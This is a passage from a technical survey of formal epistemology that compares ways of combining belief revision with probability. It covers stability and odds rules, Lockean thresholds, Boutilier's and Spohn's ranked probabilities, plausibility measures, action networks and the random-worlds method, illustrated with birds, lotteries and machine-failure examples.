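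*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) objects that stability puts implausible constraints on what an agent can believe at a given time, and rejects the idea that rational beliefs should be stable in Leitgeb's sense. The version it criticises is stricter than the Humean thesis, because it uses one threshold for both stability and belief and does not let that threshold vary with the evidence. But relaxing these two requirements would not help with the machine, because even the Humean thesis requires the strongest belief to be stable.

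The odds rule errs in the other direction. It can lead an agent to believe something that is probably false, whereas a stable belief always has a probability of at least 0.5. In the machine, a world with one failure is 49 times less probable than the world with none. With q = 40, the agent therefore believes that all hundred parts will work, although the probability of this is only 0.13. With q = 50, it believes that at most one part will fail, which still has a probability of only 0.40.

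Both rules also depend on how finely one divides the worlds. The following table shows this for the aviary, using a stability threshold of one half and q = 2. The aviary's four worlds had probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Worlds | Strongest stable belief | Strongest belief by the odds rule |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | It flies and sings (0.6) | It flies and sings (0.6) |
| Each divided equally by a ring on the left or right leg | None beyond logical truths | It flies and sings (0.6) |
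| Only "flies and sings" divided, equally among ten ring colours | It flies or sings (0.95) | It only flies (0.25) |

In the last row, each kind of bird that flies and sings has a probability of only 0.06, so "only flies" is the most probable world and, under the odds rule, the agent rules out all the others. The odds rule can thus lead the agent to believe something improbable, whereas the agent loses beliefs when the stability rule goes wrong. Mierzewski mentions refined versions of the odds rule that allow a different limit for each pair of worlds. These could prevent the mistake, but someone would have to adjust the limits for each new distinction.

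Lin and Kelly reply that acceptance is relative to a question, whose possible answers determine the worlds. If the question is only whether the bird flies and sings, the rings do not matter. This reply works for a single question, but the AND rule can still fail when an agent combines the answers to several questions. If the keeper of the machine asks about each part separately, the stability rule lets the keeper believe that each part will work, since each has a probability of 0.98. Together, the hundred beliefs imply that no part will fail, but the keeper would not believe this if the question were about all the parts at once.

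### Keeping the threshold and giving up closure

Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson study a simpler method in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*. The agent updates its probabilities by conditioning. Both before and after the update, it believes exactly the propositions whose probability is at or above a fixed threshold, as the Lockean thesis requires. Its beliefs therefore always match its probabilities, but they need not be closed under logical consequence.

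Giving up closure also avoids two problems that Lin and Kelly raise for threshold rules. In one, the threshold is 0.75, and three lottery tickets have chances of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. An agent that must believe whatever follows from its beliefs together accepts that the second and third tickets will lose, and therefore that the first will win. If it then learns that the third ticket has been withdrawn, the first ticket's chance of winning rises to 0.67, but the agent stops believing that it will win, because the second ticket's chance of losing has fallen to 0.67, below the threshold. Without closure, the agent would never have believed that the first ticket would win, because its chance was only 0.50. In general, a belief whose own probability meets the threshold cannot become less probable when the agent learns one of its consequences.

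The other problem is that reasoning by cases can fail, which Lin and Kelly derive for rules with different thresholds for different propositions. This cannot happen with a single threshold. If a proposition has a probability of at least 0.75 given E and at least 0.75 given not-E, its overall probability is a weighted average of the two, so it is also at least 0.75.

The three methods give up different things. In AGM terms, the threshold method always satisfies Inclusion but can violate Preservation. In the lottery, the agent already believes that the third ticket will lose, yet learning this makes it stop believing that the second will lose.

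| Method | Beliefs always closed | Inclusion | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Odds rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed threshold | No | Yes | No |

The inverse of the golden ratio, about 0.618, is an important bound on the threshold in Shear and Fitelson's comparison of this method with AGM. The ten birds from the discussion of the AND rule show one case where this bound matters. Two of them fly and sing, four only fly, and four only sing. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent believes that a randomly picked bird flies and that it sings. If the agent then learns that the bird sings, the probability that it does not fly is four in six, or 0.67. The agent has learned something it already believed, and has switched from believing that the bird flies to believing that it does not.

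If an agent believes both E and X at a threshold above 0.618, learning E can make it lose its belief in X but cannot make it believe ¬X. At threshold t, the probability of E is at least t and that of ¬X is at most 1 − t, so after the agent learns E, the probability of ¬X is at most (1 − t)/t. This is below t exactly when t² + t > 1, which holds for every t above 0.618.

Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, use an adapted Lockean thesis to compare numerical and all-or-nothing accounts of supposing something to be true. They take their results to support the common view that conditioning is the probabilistic version of belief revision. That view is compatible with Lin and Kelly's theorem, because two methods can correspond in this looser sense without always leading to the same beliefs.

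## Formalisms that hold probabilities and rankings together

An agent can keep a ranking and probabilities in one model, without deriving its beliefs from its probabilities, as long as the model specifies how the two interact. Two earlier examples are good tests of such a model. Deciding whether to buy a net for Tweety's enclosure requires a probability for an unlikely event, and reasoning about the machine with a hundred parts requires many beliefs that are each slightly uncertain.

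### Probabilities within each level of plausibility

Boutilier (2013), in *The Probability of a Possibility*, a paper from 1993, arranges worlds in a plausibility order and also gives each one a positive weight. The order takes priority, and weights matter only between worlds on the same level. When the agent learns A, it keeps only the most plausible A-worlds, and the probability of B becomes B's share of their weight:

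P(B ↑ A) = weight of the most plausible A-worlds where B is true / weight of all the most plausible A-worlds.

Boutilier calls this a counterfactual probability because it is defined even when the agent is certain that A is false. Before learning anything, the agent gives probability 0 to all worlds except the most plausible ones overall, and it believes exactly the propositions that have probability 1.

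His example is diagnosis. Defaults can rule out every explanation of a symptom except a fault in one of three components, but they don't indicate which to test first. With names and numbers added, a mechanic's model might look like this.

| Level | Faulty parts, with shares of the level's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | None (1) |
| 1 | Only the pump (0.6), only the valve (0.3), only the fuse (0.1) |
| 2 | Pump and valve (0.5), pump and fuse (0.3), valve and fuse (0.2) |
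| 3 | All three (1) |

When the machine stops, the mechanic discards level 0, believes that exactly one part is faulty, and checks the pump first. If the pump works, the probability of a faulty valve rises to 0.75. If the mechanic had learned at the outset that at least two parts were faulty, level 2 would have applied, and the probability of a faulty pump would have been 0.8.

Boutilier proves that these revisions satisfy the AGM postulates and agree with conditioning whenever the new information had positive probability. This is compatible with Lin and Kelly's theorem, which does not cover rules by which an agent believes only what has probability 1. In a fair lottery, the worlds in which different tickets win all share level 0, as they would in a ranking, but here the agent also knows the odds.

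Small risks are harder to handle. If the zoo believes that Tweety will stay, it gives escape a probability of 0 and will not pay anything for a net. If it gives escape a probability of 0.02, it no longer believes that Tweety will stay. Likewise, a mechanic who believes that each of the hundred parts will hold gives "some part will fail" a probability of 0 instead of 0.87.

Boutilier defends this by interpreting probability 0 as marking something the agent does not currently treat as a serious possibility, not something impossible. Accepting a default can be worthwhile if the benefit of simpler reasoning outweighs the risk of error. A keeper planning lunch can reasonably accept the default, but would have to withdraw the belief before deciding about the net. Boutilier leaves open how to choose which defaults to accept.

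The model can save some computation. If each level has a sentence describing it, as in System Z, the agent can find the first level compatible with A and then condition an ordinary probability function on both A and the sentence for that level. This conditioning covers fewer worlds than a full probability calculation, but the agent still has to add up their weights.

A second surprise causes a further problem, because Boutilier specifies the agent's new probabilities but not its new counterfactual probabilities. One option is to use natural revision and leave every world's weight unchanged. Another is to shift worlds by the strength of the evidence, as Goldszmidt and Pearl do, but this can merge levels. For example, after the machine stops, an unreliable test might favour "two faults" just enough to bring level 2 down to level 1. "Only the pump" has 0.6 of one level's weight and "pump and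 valve" has 0.5 of the other's, but the model provides no way to compare these shares. Boutilier acknowledges that it is unclear how to reconcile them.

### Ranked probabilities and Spohn's reservations

Spohn defines a similar measure that uses numerical ranks. It gives each proposition A a pair ⟨κ(A), π(A)⟩, where κ is a ranking function and π is a probability within a rank. When two propositions do not overlap, their union takes the pair with the lower rank. If the ranks are equal, the union keeps that rank and the probabilities are added. In the mechanic's model, "the pump is faulty" includes worlds of ranks 1, 2 and 3, but its pair is ⟨1, 0.6⟩ because only the worlds of rank 1 determine it.

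This measure is equivalent to a list of probability functions, one for each rank in use. Unlike the lexicographic probabilities described earlier, it can use ranks such as 0, 3 and 7 instead of first, second and third, so the gaps can represent firmness of belief. But Spohn scales the probabilities at each rank to sum to 1, so merging ranks raises the same difficulty as in Boutilier's model. One could avoid this by writing each world's probability as a number times a power of ε and leaving the numbers unscaled. That would require numbers that are comparable across ranks and a similarly precise description of each uncertain report.

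Spohn finds the unified measure theoretically attractive but doesn't adopt it. The measure gives probability 0 to whatever the agent disbelieves, so his objection to equating belief with near certainty applies here too. He contrasts his view with those of Richard Jeffrey, who proposed dropping belief and using only probability, and Isaac Levi, who lets the two interact. In Levi's view, "full beliefs" determine which possibilities are serious, and only those have probabilities. A full belief has probability 1 because the inquiry excludes possibilities in which it is false, not because the agent would bet everything on it.

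Probabilities in turn determine which full beliefs Levi's agent adds. In the simplest version, the agent rejects a possible answer h when

Q(h) < q × M(h),

where Q(h) is the probability of h, q is the agent's boldness, from 0 to 1, and M(h) is smaller the more informative h is. Take the keeper who gives the vet 0.48, quarantine 0.32 and escape 0.20, and suppose that M is one third for each. With q = 0.7, the cutoff is 0.233, so the keeper rejects only escape. The greatest boldness at which escape would survive is 0.20 × 3 = 0.6, and Levi takes the difference from 1, here 0.4, as its degree of surprise. Quarantine has a degree of 0.04 and the vet 0. These degrees obey Shackle's minimum law, although they come from probabilities. But once the keeper has rejected escape, it has no probability, and a search of the neighbourhood seems pointless at any price.

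Spohn cannot draw Levi's boundary, because in his theory all beliefs come in degrees and none has the special status of a full belief. His policy of keeping the two theories separate lets an agent use ranks for belief and probabilities for decisions, including decisions about small risks. But nothing requires the ranks and probabilities to agree, so the mechanic can, without violating either theory, believe that all hundred parts will hold and bet heavily that one will fail.

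### One algebra for both

Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures*, look instead for the structure that probabilities and ranks share. They ask when a plausibility measure has an operation ⊕ that works like addition and an operation ⊗ that works like multiplication, so that

Pl(A ∪ B) = Pl(A) ⊕ Pl(B), if A and B do not overlap

Pl(A ∩ B) = Pl(A ∣ B) ⊗ Pl(B).

| Measure | ⊕ | ⊗ |
|---|---|---|
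| Probability | Addition | Multiplication |
| Ranking function | Minimum | Addition |
| Possibility measure | Maximum | Minimum or multiplication, depending on how one defines conditioning |

Suppose two non-overlapping propositions are each replaced by one at least as plausible, and the replacements don't overlap either. An order-preserving ⊕ exists exactly when such a replacement never makes the union less plausible. Belief functions, which measure how strongly evidence supports a proposition, can violate this condition. In Ellsberg's urn, the evidence that a ball is not red fully supports "black or yellow" but gives no support to "black" or to "yellow". "Yellow" and ∅ then both have value 0, but the union of "black" and "yellow" has value 1 while the union of "black" and ∅ has value 0, so no function of the two values can produce both results.

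The most useful further condition on ⊗ is that it can be undone, as division undoes multiplication. When possibility measures use the minimum for ⊗, it cannot always be undone, and independence may hold in only one direction. Suppose "bird" has possibility 0.75, "flightless bird" 0.5 and "penguin" 0.25. Once we know that an animal is a bird, learning that it is flightless leaves the possibility of "penguin" at 0.25, but learning that it is a penguin raises the possibility of "flightless" from 0.5 to 1. With probabilities and ranks, independence is always symmetric.

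Friedman and Halpern identify conditions under which independence obeys the rules that Bayesian networks rely on. Someone can therefore draw a network before deciding whether to fill its tables with probabilities or ranks. In 1992 Adnan Darwiche and Matthew Ginsberg proposed a similar generalization of probability, in which one value is at least as high as another if adding something to the second gives the first. Friedman and Halpern object that this ignores any order of worlds that the user has already supplied. They also find Weydert's 1994 version too narrow, because it requires that any two values can be compared and that its operations apply to every pair of values. Friedman and Halpern's own conditions cover more measures, but the two leave open whether efficient network algorithms need the extra structure that Darwiche assumed.

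A shared algebra lets people reuse theorems and programs, but it doesn't give one measure the advantages of another. Whether small risks add up and whether beliefs are closed under conjunction still depend on which operation is used for ⊕. Pairs of ranks and unscaled weights also fit the algebra, but belief then has to depend on the ranks alone. If the agent believed every proposition with a better pair than its negation, it would believe anything with more than half the weight at the lowest rank, and the AND rule would fail again.

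### Action networks

*Action Networks* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013), a paper from 1994, applies this shared structure to checking plans. An action network is a diagram of causes and effects whose links the user can describe with probabilities, with ranks, or with logical arguments that specify when a cause produces its effect. Darwiche and Goldszmidt implemented action networks on CNETS, an experimental program by Darwiche that supports all three.

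In their main example, which uses ranks, a car's engine failing to run has rank 2 if someone turns the key. If nobody does, running and not running both have rank 0. The network has to represent time, and the obvious method, linking the engine's state at each moment to its state at the next, predicts poorly. Suppose the engine starts with probability 0.9 when someone turns the key. After any number of failed attempts, this model still gives the next one a 0.9 probability of success, because it has no way to carry forward a fault in the car.

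Darwiche and Goldszmidt therefore add a variable for "suppressors", such as a banana in the tailpipe, that block a cause from having its usual effect. A suppressor of strength i has rank i, and it overrides the cause if i is at least the rank of the effect failing to occur. When a suppressor is active or the cause is absent, the engine stays in its previous state. Suppressors also tend to persist, and a change from strength j to strength i has rank ∣i − j∣.

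Now suppose the engine is off and does not start when the driver turns the key. Only a suppressor of strength 2 explains this. At the next attempt, the engine stays off if the suppressor remains (rank 0) and starts if the suppressor has disappeared (rank 2), so the agent believes with firmness 2 that the engine will not start. If the engine had started the first time, the agent would have expected it to keep running after the driver let go of the key.

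The same network also supports backward reasoning. In a version of the Yale shooting problem, a standard puzzle, someone fires a gun that was loaded earlier, and the agent concludes that the victim is dead. If the victim turns out to be alive, the agent concludes that someone unloaded the gun before the shot, but cannot tell exactly when.

But CNETS users must still choose between the two measures. Darwiche and Goldszmidt list mixed networks, along with utilities, as future work. A planner could build a network with ranks and later replace them with probabilities, keeping the same diagram. Replacing the ranks matters for long plans, because representing time produces the long chains in which ranks overstate belief.

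### Random worlds

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 1996) presents the random-worlds method, which takes both statistics and defaults as input and returns probabilities. The method treats the default "birds normally fly" as the statistic "the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1". The user can also include strict laws and facts about individuals.

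A world here specifies the properties and relations of each of N individuals. The method treats all worlds as equally likely. The agent's degree of belief in a proposition is the fraction of the worlds fitting the agent's information that make the proposition true. Since N is usually large but unknown, the method takes the limit of this fraction as N grows, and then lets the tolerance in "approximately" shrink to 0.

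Suppose that 80% of Quakers and 30% of Republicans are pacifists, and that Nixon is the only person in both groups. If each group has ten people, we can count the ways to choose the pacifists.

| Nixon | Choices among the other nine Quakers | Choices among the other nine Republicans | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pacifist | 36 (seven pacifists) | 36 (two pacifists) | 1,296 |
| Is not a pacifist | 9 (eight pacifists) | 84 (three pacifists) | 756 |

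The degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist is 1,296 / 2,052, or about 0.63. In general, if the two proportions are α and β, it is

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

If both proportions are 0.8, the degree of belief is 0.94, because the two groups provide separate evidence for the same conclusion. If "Quakers are normally pacifists" is a default, α tends to 1, and so does the degree of belief, as long as the proportion for Republicans is above 0. If "Republicans are normally not pacifists" is also a default, the degree of belief depends on which proportion approaches its limit faster, so the method gives no value unless the user specifies the relative strengths of the defaults. If they are equally strong, the degree of belief is one half.

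The method also avoids the drowning problem, since penguins inherit warm-bloodedness from birds even though they do not fly. If the agent believes only what has degree 1, its beliefs satisfy System P. In a lottery with a known number N of tickets, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so the agent does not believe that a particular ticket will lose. If it knows only that the number is large, it believes that any particular ticket will lose but also that someone will win. With ranks, believing of each ticket that it will lose would be inconsistent with believing that someone will win. Friedman, Halpern and Koller, in *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited*, show that ε-semantics and qualitative plausibility measures avoid this inconsistency when there are infinitely many tickets. With finitely many, the AND rule still produces it.

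The result depends on how the zoo enters its information. If it enters "about 2% of such birds escape", it gets the probability it needs to decide about the net but does not believe that Tweety will stay. If it enters "such birds normally stay", it believes that Tweety will stay, and the probability of escape is 0. The zoo faces the same choice in Boutilier's model.

Bacchus and colleagues discuss several other difficulties, including that the answers random worlds gives depend on the vocabulary. If "white" is the only property in the language, an object about which the agent knows nothing is white with probability 1/2. If the user divides "not white" into "red" and "blue", the probability falls to 1/3. They report a result by Halpern and Koller that essentially any interesting method that goes beyond deduction depends on representation in this way. This makes the dependence less of an objection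 to random worlds in particular, but someone still has to choose the vocabulary.

The method also learns poorly from samples. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, the probability that a bird outside the sample flies is still one half, because the method treats sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated. A variant that assigns a general tendency to each property does learn from samples, but too readily. It infers from "all giraffes are tall" that almost everything is tall.

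Computing the degrees of belief is intractable in general, partly because the language includes first-order logic, and no program can decide whether every first-order formula is valid. It is easier when the information concerns only properties of individuals, not relations between them. The number of worlds with given proportions then grows roughly as e^(N × H), where H is the entropy of those proportions. For large N, almost all the worlds that fit the information have proportions close to those with the highest entropy, so the agent can often calculate using only those worlds. The maximum-entropy system for defaults described earlier is a special case in which all defaults share one tolerance. Maximizing entropy is also hard in general, though Bacchus and colleagues say that heuristic methods work efficiently in practical cases.

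The random-worlds method turns statements about a whole class, such as "most birds fly", into degrees of belief about individuals, such as Tweety. Friedman and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of statement using plausibility measures instead of probabilities, but they leave a method for getting from one to the other to future work.
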